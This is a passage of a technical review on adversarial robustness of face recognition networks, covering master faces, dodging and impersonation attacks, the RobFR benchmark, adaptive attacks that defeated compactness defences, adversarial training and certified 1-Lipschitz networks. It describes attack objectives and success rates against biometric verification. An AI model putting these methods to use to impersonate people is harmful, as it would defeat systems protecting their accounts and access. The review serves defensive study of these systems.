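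These tests show that master faces transfer poorly, but the newer networks could still have master faces of their own. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that a master face is specific to one network. The network used to create one of their faces accepted it in 34.7% of comparisons, against 3.3% for strangers. A network with the same architecture but different training photographs accepted it in 0.8%, against 0.3% for strangers.

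Terhörst and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect master faces to become less effective. If no two people are close enough to match, only a limited number of them can lie within matching distance of a single face. They calculated this number for up to ten dimensions and extrapolated to higher ones. At 128 or more dimensions, it was a tiny fraction of the people the sphere could hold. They warn that the extrapolation gives only rough sizes. It also assumes that faces are spread evenly over the whole sphere, and real faces are not.

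Several of the researchers behind the subsphere attack have since returned to master faces. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, accept that earlier master faces did no better than chance on modern systems. They tailored new ones to the network under attack, choosing sets of faces whose caps together covered as many people as possible. With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as strangers' faces would.

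The absolute risk is still small at a strict threshold. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, 30 strangers would together match about 0.03% of enrolled people, and 9.5 times that is just under 0.3%. A larger advantage would require a much more crowded embedding space.

### Adversarial examples or false matches

All these faces are adversarial examples in the broad sense, but most have no original photograph and no perturbation budget. They could equally be false matches that an attacker found by searching, rather than chance matches between similar strangers.

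The choice of defence depends on which description is right. Making a network less sensitive to small pixel changes protects the area around each photograph, but it does not prevent the embedding of a quite different face from falling in the same cap. Preventing that requires a narrower cap, or a network that places the embeddings of people with different attributes further apart.

Some master faces are clearly close to ordinary adversarial examples. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes nine pictures that all look like the same chosen person. A viewer can hardly tell them apart, but they match different people, and together they match 58.5% of the people in LFW.

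The faces made by Kim, Paik and colleagues are harder to classify. Natural false matches occur mainly between people who look alike, whereas these faces differ from their targets in apparent gender or race. But they often transfer between networks. Faces computed on one open network succeeded against 76% to 99.7% of LFW photographs on another with a different architecture and training data. Both networks must therefore respond to something that the artificial face and the target have in common.

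That common element might be a visible resemblance, such as the shape of the eyes or jaw, or a faint pattern added by the inverse network. The choice of inverse network affected the results. At Amazon's 0.99 threshold, one gave success rates of 4.5% to 13.7% on LFW and FairFace, and the other gave at most 3.3%. A direct test would be to photograph real people who look like the artificial faces. If their photographs also matched the targets, the artificial faces would be false matches found by search. If not, the match would probably depend on details of the generated pictures that people do not see.

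## Do tighter groups resist attack? The experiments

If tight, well-separated groups protect a network, fooling a face network trained with a margin loss should take a larger perturbation than fooling one trained with plain softmax. The other three views give no reason to expect this. The main evidence from faces is RobFR, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Two other sets of experiments re-tested the compactness defences and attacked networks after neural collapse, but on classifiers of small images, mostly with 10 or 100 classes.

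### How RobFR measures resistance

Yang and colleagues attacked 15 undefended face networks with full access to their weights. They used the pairs of photographs from the LFW test, with pairs showing the same person for dodging and pairs showing two different people for impersonation. In each pair, they altered one photograph until the network's answer changed. Each network used the match threshold at which it was most accurate on LFW.

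For every pair, they looked for the smallest perturbation that worked. With FGSM and two iterative gradient attacks, they raised the budget until the attack succeeded and then narrowed it down by repeated halving. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack minimises the perturbation directly. Let x be the original photograph, x′ the altered one, D(x′) the squared distance between the embeddings of x′ and the reference photograph, and T the match threshold as a squared distance. For dodging, the attack minimises

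‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(0, T − D(x′))

The second term is positive only while the system declares a match. Once the attack succeeds, that term is zero, and the first term keeps shrinking the perturbation. A search sets the constant c, which balances the two terms. For impersonation, D(x′) − T replaces T − D(x′).

The C&W attack found smaller perturbations than the other attacks under the l2 norm, so its figures are the closest to the true minimum. They are still upper bounds on that minimum, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations.

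The networks take pictures of different sizes, which makes plain l2 norms hard to compare. Yang and colleagues therefore divided each norm by the square root of the number of colour values to get the root-mean-square change, measured in steps on the 0–255 colour scale. For example, changing half of the colour values by one step each gives 0.71.

### Five losses on one architecture

Five of the networks share the IResNet50 architecture and differ in their training loss. The table gives the median smallest perturbation under the C&W attack. The second column gives the angle from a typical stranger's embedding to the edge of the cap, assuming strangers are 90° from the template.

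| Training loss | Stranger's angle to the cap | Dodging | Impersonation | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 20.0° | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.49 |
| SphereFace | 21.2° | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| AM-Softmax | 27.3° | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| CosFace | 12.9° | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| ArcFace | 16.1° | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.43 |

Yang and colleagues found that, of the five networks, the plain softmax network was the hardest to impersonate someone on under every attack and norm they tried. The compactness argument predicts the opposite. For dodging under C&W, softmax ranked in the middle. They conclude that learning more discriminative embeddings does not substantially improve robustness.

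The thresholds explain part of the result. With ArcFace's wider cap, a stranger's embedding has 20% less distance to cover than with softmax, and impersonation took a 13% smaller perturbation. For CosFace, the distance is 35% shorter and the perturbation 23% smaller. The thresholds could account for both gaps entirely, and these two networks may even be slightly less sensitive than the softmax one. But thresholds can't explain the SphereFace and AM-Softmax results, because on those networks a stranger's embedding has further to move, yet impersonation still takes a smaller perturbation. The calculation depends on the 90° assumption, which is well supported for margin-trained networks but less certain for plain softmax.

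Adding the two perturbations removes most of the threshold's influence. As shown earlier, wherever the threshold lies, the distances for dodging and impersonation add up to 90° − g, where g is the angle between two photographs of the same person. If embeddings move at a similar rate in both directions, the sum of the two perturbations measures the pixel change needed to cross that total distance. Softmax still has the highest sum, but ArcFace's is only 4% lower and CosFace's 6% lower.

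So there is no sign here that margins help. If margins reduced g in these networks, as they are designed to, the total distance grew and the networks must have become more sensitive by at least as much. That would contradict the main premise of the compactness argument, that sensitivity stays the same when the groups tighten. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues did not report g for each network.

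The comparison also has only one network per loss, so a gap between two networks may not come from their losses. AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same formula, but their sums differ by 0.17, which is more than the difference between softmax and any other network except AM-Softmax. Something else must have differed, such as the margin, the scale or the course of training. The small gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence that softmax is better. The table is better evidence that no margin loss made a large difference, since every network failed at a change of less than one step per colour value.

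### Architecture and transfer

Yang and colleagues also trained seven architectures with the CosFace loss. They conclude that architecture affects resistance to attack more than the loss does, and that larger networks usually resist better. The perturbation sizes are again medians under the C&W attack.

| Architecture | Weights (millions) | Dodging | Impersonation | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
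| IResNet50 | 43.6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| MobileFaceNet | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.01 |

The finding holds for dodging, where fooling the best architecture took a 44% larger perturbation than fooling the worst, while the gap between the best and worst losses was 21%. It doesn't hold for impersonation, where the gaps were 41% for architectures and 45% for losses. Network size doesn't fully explain the differences between architectures, because the smallest network, MobileFaceNet, did better than four larger ones. No architecture came close to withstanding the usual budget of 8 steps.

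Architecture also affected transfer. Yang and colleagues made perturbations with a budget of 8 on each network and tried them on the others. Perturbations transferred well within a family of architectures and among networks trained with additive margins. They transferred worst from FaceNet, which has a different architecture and uses the triplet loss. Maps of the image regions behind each network's output showed that different networks relied on different parts of the same face. An attack that hid small squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks while computing the perturbation transferred better, presumably because the perturbation depended less on the region that one network relied on.

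*FACESEC* (2021) tested the attacker's knowledge of the architecture and of the training photographs separately. Dodging attacks on FaceNet with an adversarial sticker succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture, and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training set. This complicates the view that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same faint cues from the data, but does not refute it. The attacker who knew only the architecture trained a substitute network on other photographs of the same people, which could contain the same cues.

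Transferred impersonation attacks fail more often than transferred dodging attacks, whereas in most of RobFR's white-box tests dodging attacks failed more often. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) used an ArcFace network to make perturbations, then tested them on face systems that competitors had built to resist attack. Against the winning system, one method succeeded in 40.6% of dodging attempts and 19.8% of impersonation attempts, and another succeeded in 14.0% and 6.1%. Two other entries showed the same pattern. The fourth did not, but it had an error rate of 39% on unaltered photographs.

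### Newer face networks

RobFR predates AdaFace and most face transformers, and no comparably controlled test seems to cover either. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) includes AdaFace, but it studies software that removes identity from photographs. The researchers computed perturbations on a CosFace network and tested the results on other networks. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the most effective attack passed AdaFace's threshold in about 39% of cases and ArcFace's in about 24%. AdaFace's adaptive margin gave no advantage in this test, but the result can't be attributed to the loss alone because the networks may differ in other ways.

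Margin losses look much better when nobody has optimised the disturbance to fool the network. *OODFace* (2024) tested 19 face networks on photographs with natural changes in appearance, such as ageing and accessories. AdaFace had the highest average accuracy among the publicly released models. In a comparison of the same five losses as in RobFR, CosFace and ArcFace tied for first with 97.17%, so the losses that handle natural variation best are not the ones that best resist impersonation.

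The same distinction probably explains a result that seems to favour ArcFace. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that electromagnetic interference fooled networks trained with several other losses, but nearly all those trained with ArcFace resisted it completely. The exception was GhostFaceNet, whose weakness the researchers attribute to a lower capacity to learn. Such interference is much closer to random noise than to a perturbation computed from the network's gradient.

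The evidence on transformers comes from general image classifiers. *MIMIR* (2023) summarises conflicting results: one study found convolutional networks more robust than transformers of equal size under FGSM but less robust under PGD, and later work found that well-tuned convolutional networks could match transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) adds that early claims of transformers' greater robustness were often based on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. These results give little reason to expect that switching to a transformer would protect a face system.

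### Why the standard attack misjudged a compact network

The strongest evidence that tighter groups resist attack came from defended image classifiers, including one that Pang and colleagues trained with their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss. It classified about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly without adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined this defence and twelve other published ones, and circumvented all thirteen.

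They began with the scores the network gives each class. An MMC network's score for a class is minus the distance from the embedding to that class's centre. The highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the image's embedding was almost exactly on its own class's centre and far from every other one, as recommended in the compactness argument.

These scores stop an ordinary PGD attack on the softmax loss from working. The gradient of that loss depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes, and here each is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to change the image in, even if the network is easy to fool.

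Tramèr and colleagues first divided all the scores by a large constant, which makes the wrong classes' probabilities large enough for the attack to use. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. Since the division doesn't change which class has the highest score, and so doesn't change the classifier's answers, this drop suggested that the attack had been failing for numerical reasons.

They then stopped using the softmax loss. For each wrong class i, they minimised

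‖f(x′) − μ_i‖²

where μ_i is the fixed centre of that class. They did this for all nine wrong classes in turn, and the attack succeeds on an image if any of the nine attempts does. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031, or about 8 colour steps.

Tramèr and colleagues say that the original evaluation included no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues did report PGD attacks on the MMC loss itself. Those attacks left 24.8% accuracy after 50 steps. Attacking distances instead of probabilities was therefore not enough by itself, and trying every wrong class probably contributed to the difference.

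The successful attack has the same objective as an impersonation attack on a face network, except that it targets the class centre instead of the template. RobFR's attacks also work directly on distances between embeddings, so vanishing softmax gradients do not affect its results for margin-trained networks.

### Re-testing with AutoAttack

An attack designed by hand can't be repeated for every new defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to provide a minimum standard. It combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any one of them succeeds:

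- A version of PGD that needs no hand-set step size, run for 100 steps on the softmax loss.
- The same method with a different objective, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the network's scores, with up to 5,000 tries.

The DLR objective avoids the numerical problem in MMC networks. If the correct class has the highest score z_y, and z₂ and z₃ are the next two, the basic version is

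DLR = −(z_y − z₂) / (z_y − z₃)

The attack is designed to raise this ratio until it becomes positive, which happens only when another class scores higher than the correct one. With scores of 0, −180 and −200, the ratio is −0.9. Dividing all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.9, so spreading the scores further apart does not flatten the objective.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, along with each defence's own reported accuracy.

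| Defence | Unaltered images | Reported under attack | PGD, softmax loss | PGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues' separated layers | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| MMC loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MMC loss, adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

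For the MMC network, changing the objective reduced accuracy from 89.48% to zero. Random search, which doesn't use the gradient, had already reduced it to 35.82%. When such an attack does so much better than one that follows the gradient, the gradient is probably misleading.

SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Pang and colleagues used as a check, had left accuracy at a similar 37%. Adversarial perturbations existed for every image, but both attacks were too weak to find them all. Such attacks can disprove a claim of robustness when they succeed, but a model that withstands them may still be vulnerable.

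The network by Mustafa and colleagues had a more common problem, which was that its original evaluation had mostly used an attack that was too weak. The longer, self-adjusting version of PGD reduced its accuracy to 8.16%, even on the softmax loss.

Under AutoAttack, the network that combined the MMC loss with adversarial training had 43.48% accuracy, slightly less than the 44.04% for standard adversarial training. The two networks may differ in other respects, but there is no sign that the MMC loss improved robustness. Standard adversarial training scored only three points below its reported figure, so AutoAttack does not defeat every defence.

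Neither re-evaluation included MadNet, the defence by Rozenberg and colleagues that also limits the Jacobian, so its results are less clearly overturned. But they rest on ten-step PGD, the kind of test that overestimated the robustness of the other two defences.

### Attacks on collapsed networks

Neural collapse is the extreme case of compactness. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it survives an attack. They trained two convolutional architectures, VGG and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes from ImageNet. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained for 400 passes through the images to make sure collapse had set in.

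Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 colour steps hardly changed the collapsed arrangement. But after a PGD attack with a maximum change of 8 colour steps, the embeddings no longer formed tight groups around the means of their true classes, and the network classified none of the attacked images correctly.

When Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked images by the class the network now gave them, much of the structure reappeared. The mean of each new group was only a small angle from the mean of the natural images of that class, although different classes in CIFAR-10 are 96.4° apart. The attack had moved the embeddings almost the whole way from one class to another, which they call cluster leaping. The attack was designed only to increase the loss for the correct class, so it could have left the embeddings in the empty space between classes.

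A second attack tried to make the network classify each image as the next class in a fixed cycle, and it succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked groups were again spread at nearly equal angles and closely aligned with the natural class means, but their lengths were unequal. The individual embeddings were also more scattered than those of natural images.

This is consistent with Papyan and colleagues' finding that the perturbation needed to fool a network grows during collapse. Su and colleagues measured attack success at a fixed perturbation budget, and the perturbation needed can grow yet remain within that budget for every image.

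Leaping is also a problem for defences that reject any embedding far from all the class centres, because an attacked image that ends up close to the wrong centre is hard to detect by distance. The scatter in the attacked groups might still reveal some attacks, but an attacker could aim for the exact centre, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

Su and colleagues then looked for where in the network the damage occurs. In the early layers of an ordinarily trained network, the attacked images were about as well grouped as natural ones. A classifier that picked the nearest class mean in an early layer still identified about 40% of the attacked images correctly. The later layers amplified the change made by the attack until the groupings broke down. The 40% is not a measure of robustness, however, because the attack targeted the output of the whole network. An attack on the early-layer classifier itself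 would probably reduce its accuracy much further.

### Robust networks with and without collapse

Adversarial training also produced neural collapse. By the end of training, the natural and attacked training images formed simplexes that coincided. The attacked images were more scattered around the class means but stayed with their own class. A classifier that chose the nearest class mean was also robust.

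TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also fitted the training data, with both parts of its loss approaching zero, but its embeddings did not collapse. Its measures of scatter and of departure from a simplex were about ten times as large as those of standard adversarial training. Yet TRADES was slightly more robust than the standard method in the comparison by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues.

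When collapse and robustness do occur together, they do so only on the training images. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that new images do not collapse in an ordinary network, and found that they collapse even less in a robustly trained one. A network in use needs to be robust on new images, and this evidently does not require those images to form tight points.

### Neither sufficient nor necessary

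Compactness is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Attacks within the usual budget fooled the MMC network and the collapsed networks on essentially every image, even though their classes were tight and widely separated. TRADES, by contrast, produces robust classifiers with much looser classes.

Both statements are about the embeddings of unaltered images. If the embeddings of all possible attacked copies also stayed close to their own class, the network would be robust by definition. The coinciding simplexes after adversarial training partly describe that robustness, so they don't show that compactness caused it.

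The defences failed because nothing in their losses kept the sensitivity K low, so the counterexamples do not rule out that distance between classes helps when K stays the same. Researchers still propose this geometry as protection. *3D-ANC* (2025), for example, tries to spread class centres at equal angles to make classifiers of three-dimensional shapes more robust.

Compactness is probably insufficient for faces too. RobFR's results also suggest this, and a face loss limits sensitivity no more than the MMC loss does. It is less certain that compactness is unnecessary for faces. Ten classes can be loose and still leave wide gaps, whereas a face system has to separate thousands of people with one threshold. If one person's photographs are typically 60° apart instead of 45°, the total room for resisting dodging and impersonation falls from 45° to 30°, and the network has to be a third less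 sensitive to compensate.

A direct experiment on faces would require training one architecture several times at each of several margins, with everything else fixed. Researchers would then measure both the angle between embeddings of the same person's photographs and the size of the smallest successful perturbation, with all thresholds set to the same false match rate. RobFR varied the loss but tested only one network per loss and set the thresholds by accuracy, so its results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from margins than against a small one.

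## What robust training and guarantees achieve, and what they cost

The compactness defences failed because their losses did not limit how far an embedding moves when the pixels change slightly. A designer can limit this more directly, either by training the network on perturbed photographs or by building it so that its sensitivity cannot exceed a fixed value. Both methods make face networks much harder to fool with small perturbations, but so far they have also reduced recognition accuracy.

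### Adversarial training for embeddings

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the photographs as they are. Adversarial training minimises it on the worst version of each photograph within a perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues write this for a face network as

min_(ω, W) (1/n) Σ_i max_(‖η_i‖∞ ≤ ε) L( f(x_i + η_i), y_i, W )

Here ω stands for the network's weights, W for the class vectors, and η_i for the perturbation of photograph x_i, which shows person y_i. The inner maximisation is a PGD attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights and class vectors to lower the loss on the attacked photographs. The attack has to run again for every batch, because old perturbations may not work on the updated network.

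Yang and colleagues used a budget of 8 colour steps and nine attack steps. Each update therefore takes nine gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, or about ten times the computation of ordinary training.

For an image classifier, the attacks used in training closely resemble those it faces in use, since both push an image from one class on a fixed list to another. In open-set recognition they differ. The training attack pushes a photograph away from its own class vector and towards those of other people in the training set. In use, the attacker starts from a person the network has never seen and aims at the template of another, so the resistance learned in training has to carry over to new people as well as new photographs.

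Zhong and Deng doubted that simply adding attacked photographs to the training data would suit face recognition, where a training set can contain millions of people. The number of possible pairs of attacker and target grows with the square of the number of people, so training can cover only a tiny share of these pairs.

### What RobFR's defended networks gained and lost

RobFR includes six adversarially trained face networks, all trained on CASIA-WebFace. The table compares them with two undefended networks by the median size, in colour steps, of the smallest perturbation that worked. The l-infinity figures come from an iterative gradient attack. The l2 figures are root-mean-square changes and come from the C&W attack.

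| Training | LFW accuracy | l-infinity, dodging | l-infinity, impersonation | l2, dodging | l2, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, undefended | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ArcFace, undefended | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial, softmax | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Adversarial, SphereFace | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
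| Adversarial, ArcFace | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |
| Adversarial, CosFace | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Adversarial, AM-Softmax | 85.0% | 11.62 (one-step attack), 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 | 2.41 |

The last row also gives the dodging figure for a one-step attack, 11.62, to show how much stronger a defence can look against a weaker attack. The other figures are upper bounds too, since they come from attacks of 20 steps (l-infinity) or 100 steps (l2).

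Adversarial training raised the l-infinity perturbation needed for a successful attack from under 2 colour steps to about 10. At a budget of 8 steps, the size used in training, fewer than half of the attacks succeeded. None of the changes to loss or architecture in RobFR improved robustness nearly as much.

Adversarial training protects less well against l2 attacks. With the softmax loss, it made the perturbation needed for a successful attack six to seven times larger under the l-infinity norm, but only about three times larger under l2. An l2 budget allows a few colour values to change by far more than 8 steps, and the training did not include such perturbations.

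Margin losses did not clearly help here either. All four gave lower accuracy on LFW than softmax. By the sum of the dodging and impersonation figures, the SphereFace network was the most resistant of the six under l-infinity and the least under l2.

Yang and colleagues also tried less demanding defences that process the photograph before it reaches an ordinary network. JPEG compression kept LFW accuracy at 99.6% and seemed to help against the l-infinity attack, but the C&W attack needed only 0.75 steps for dodging and 0.67 for impersonation, about the same as with no defence. Random changes to the input raised these figures to 1.86 and 2.02, with 99.4% accuracy. These figures nearly equal those for adversarial training under l2, but they may overstate the protection, because the gradient for one random change can be wrong for the next, and an attacker could average gradients over many changes.

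### The cost at a strict threshold

A fall in accuracy from 99.6% to 91.3% on LFW means about 520 errors in 6,000 pairs instead of 24. These figures understate the loss for a system that must keep strangers out. Kim, Paik and colleagues tested four of RobFR's adversarially trained networks at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The networks accepted 12.8% to 51.9% of same-person pairs, so even the best rejected almost half. An ordinary ArcFace network, trained on more photographs, accepted 99.7% at a slightly stricter false match rate.

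The reason seems to be that adversarial training crowded everyone's embeddings together. To keep false matches at one in 1,000, the four networks needed cosine thresholds between 0.484 and 0.918, compared with roughly 0.2 for ordinary networks at their most accurate setting. At 0.918 the cap has a radius of only 23°, yet one in 1,000 pairs of strangers is still that close together. Crowding can make a network less sensitive, since an embedding that never moves far for any change in the photograph can't move far under attack, but it leaves less room to tell people apart.

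### Repairing a finished network

Zhong and Deng's triplet term, described earlier, appears to take much less computation. The extra training usually took no more than three passes through the photographs. In each pass, Zhong and Deng randomly divided the people pictured into attackers and targets.

They also tried a simpler repair, adding attacked photographs to the extra training without the triplet term. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded at a budget of 10 colour steps, and the accuracy on YouTube Faces, a test that uses video frames. Before the repair, every attack succeeded.

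| Training set | Attack success, attacked photographs | Attack success, triplet term | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy, attacked photographs | Accuracy, triplet term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 49.5% | 27.4% | 95.6% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2 | 63.8% | 35.6% | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| MS1M | 62.6% | 61.4% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

The simpler repair also lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the triplet term can't be the main reason the drop was small. A more likely reason is that both repairs started with an accurate network and kept the ordinary loss on unaltered photographs.

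The triplet term helped least on MS1M, which has 85,164 people, compared with 9,131 in VGGFace2. The people in MS1M form about 7 billion ordered pairs, and three passes through the data would use fewer than one in a thousand of them. Zhong and Deng recommend repairing a network trained on that many people with a dataset that has fewer. When they used VGGFace2 to repair the MS1M network, the attack success rate fell to 19.5%, and accuracy on the video test was 96.8%.

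About half of impersonation attacks at a budget of 10 succeeded against RobFR's networks, which is no better than the result for most of the repaired networks. This does not show that the trade-off was a bad one, because RobFR set its thresholds by accuracy, which makes them very loose for these networks. In the tests by Kim, Paik and colleagues, the four adversarially trained networks accepted 7% to 17% of strangers at their most accurate thresholds. Zhong and Deng's threshold accepted 0.1%, which made impersonation much harder in their tests.

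Their results on handwritten digits are another reason for caution. A softmax network with the triplet term scored 96.8% under a one-step attack and 98.7% under an iterative attack with the same budget. The iterative attack should do at least as much damage, so misleading gradients probably weakened it. The face results don't show this problem, because the iterative attack succeeded more often than the one-step attack. Even so, the evidence for a small trade-off isn't reliable until the repaired networks have been tested against something like AutoAttack.

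### From resisting attacks to ruling them out

A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes adversarial training, which offers no formal guarantee, from methods that use the Lipschitz constant to prove that no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, can change the network's answer.

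A guarantee requires a known upper limit on the Lipschitz constant K of the whole network. Designers usually limit the constant of each layer, because the constants of successive layers multiply. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.1 each could together amplify a change 117 times, but with a constant of 1 they can't amplify it at all. A network with K at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz.

1-Lipschitz networks used to be hard to scale up, but *LipNeXt* describes an image classifier of this kind with billions of parameters. The classifier keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve lengths, and shifts parts of the image instead of using convolutions. The paper reports the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

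*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes a method that adds Gaussian noise to the training images and penalises the network whenever its output changes more than the chosen Lipschitz constant allows. This encourages a low constant but does not guarantee one, and random noise is a poor way to find the few directions in which a network is most sensitive.

Existing guarantees for classifiers did not carry over directly to face recognition, because they compare scores across a fixed list of classes, which face systems lack. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, proved that a 1-Lipschitz network is enough for a guarantee. They also found that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding before the system scales it to length one.

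### Why the length matters

That length limits the angle by which a perturbation can turn the embedding. Let g(x) be the embedding of photograph x before scaling, and let R be its length. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation δ can move g(x) by at most ‖δ‖, so the new embedding lies in a ball of radius ‖δ‖ around the old one. Seen from the origin, the edge of that ball is at an angle of arcsin(‖δ‖/R) from its centre, so the perturbation cannot turn the embedding by more than this angle.

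Let θ be the angle between the photograph's embedding and the template, and α the radius of the cap. The system's answer changes only if the embedding crosses the edge of the cap, which is |θ − α| away. As long as that angle is below 90°, no attack can succeed if

‖δ‖ < R · sin|θ − α|

The same formula covers dodging, where θ starts below α, and impersonation, where θ starts above α. For a network with a different Lipschitz constant K, the right-hand side is divided by K.

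For a stranger at 90° from the template and a cap of 73.9°, the sine is 0.277. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an R of 10 gives a certified radius of 2.8, which covers any perturbation with a root-mean-square change of up to 3.6 colour steps. An R of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.028, which would cover a 7-step change to any one of the 37,632 colour values and very little else.

Ordinary face training does not favor a large certified radius R. ArcFace and similar losses depend only on angles, so multiplying every g(x) by 0.01 leaves the loss unchanged but shrinks R to a hundredth of its size. Paik and colleagues found that a typical training method led to very small radii.

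There is probably also some pressure to make R small. If photographs of two people are a distance D apart in pixels, a 1-Lipschitz network cannot place their unscaled embeddings more than D apart. For embeddings of equal length R at an angle φ, this means

R ≤ D / (2 sin(φ/2))

The embeddings have to be shorter when the photographs are more alike or the loss requires a wider angle. With the 25-step difference assumed in the earlier gain calculation, two people's embeddings can be 90° apart only if R is at most 13.4. This gives the same limit as before, about 5 colour steps per value.

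A designer can't avoid this by adding a constant vector to every embedding. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) adds one in a certified measure of how similar two images look, because scaling embeddings to length one preserves the guarantee only if they were at least that long beforehand. But a constant vector also pulls everyone's embeddings towards its own direction. If the original embeddings had length 1 and the added vector had length 10, no two people's embeddings could be more than about 11.5° apart.

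Fixing K supplies the premise that the compactness argument lacked, so tighter groups do help. In the earlier example of a 74° cap, bringing an enrolled person's photographs 10° closer to the template increases the certified radius against dodging by 30%, if R stays the same. Conversely, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), another review, notes that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins gives correct guarantees, but with radii close to zero.

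### The accuracy of a certified face network

Paik and colleagues proposed another training method that gives larger radii, and released a proof-of-concept network with 22 convolutional layers. Kim, Paik and colleagues later tested its accuracy on unaltered photographs. At its most accurate threshold on LFW, it accepted 94.8% of same-person pairs and 3.2% of different-person pairs, for an accuracy of 95.8%. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it accepted 84.0% of same-person pairs.

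So it recognised people better than any of RobFR's adversarially trained networks, though still much worse than ordinary ones. Part of its lead may come from its training set, MS1MV3, which is much larger than CASIA-WebFace.

The same tests included an impersonation attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It succeeded against the certified network in 25.5% of cases, with perturbations that had an average l2 norm of 6.71. If the colour values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 9 steps per value, which is large for an adversarial example, and a guarantee for smaller perturbations doesn't rule it out. The attack succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases against the adversarially trained networks, but that doesn't make them safer, since RobFR's white-box attacks fooled such networks with changes of about 2 steps, though at looser thresholds.

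### Artificial faces against robust networks

Kim, Paik and colleagues tried their attack, which builds artificial faces from mixtures of other faces, on all five robust networks. They used LFW photographs as targets and a false match rate of one in 1,000. A certified network should resist the attack if the whole problem is high sensitivity around real photographs, but the guarantee should make little difference if the problem is that a quite different face can land in the same cap. The ranges cover five intended attributes, such as looking male or Asian.

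| Network | Match threshold (cosine) | Success with similarity scores | Success without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ArcFace | 0.590 | 0% | 0.5–4.0% |
| Adversarial, CosFace | 0.484 | 0% | 0.2–1.2% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.918 | 0% | 0.9–12.2% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.768 | 0% | 0.4–2.2% |
| Certified | 0.231 | 75.7–91.2% | 11.6–39.3% |

The certified network accepted most of the artificial faces, which does not contradict its guarantee. The guarantee is that photographs within a certain pixel distance of a given photograph get the same answer. An artificial face is a new picture, not an altered photograph of the attacker, and it can be as far from the target's photograph as any stranger's would be. The guarantee even helps the attacker, because if an artificial face lands well inside the cap, the network provably gives the same wrong answer after any small change to its pixels.

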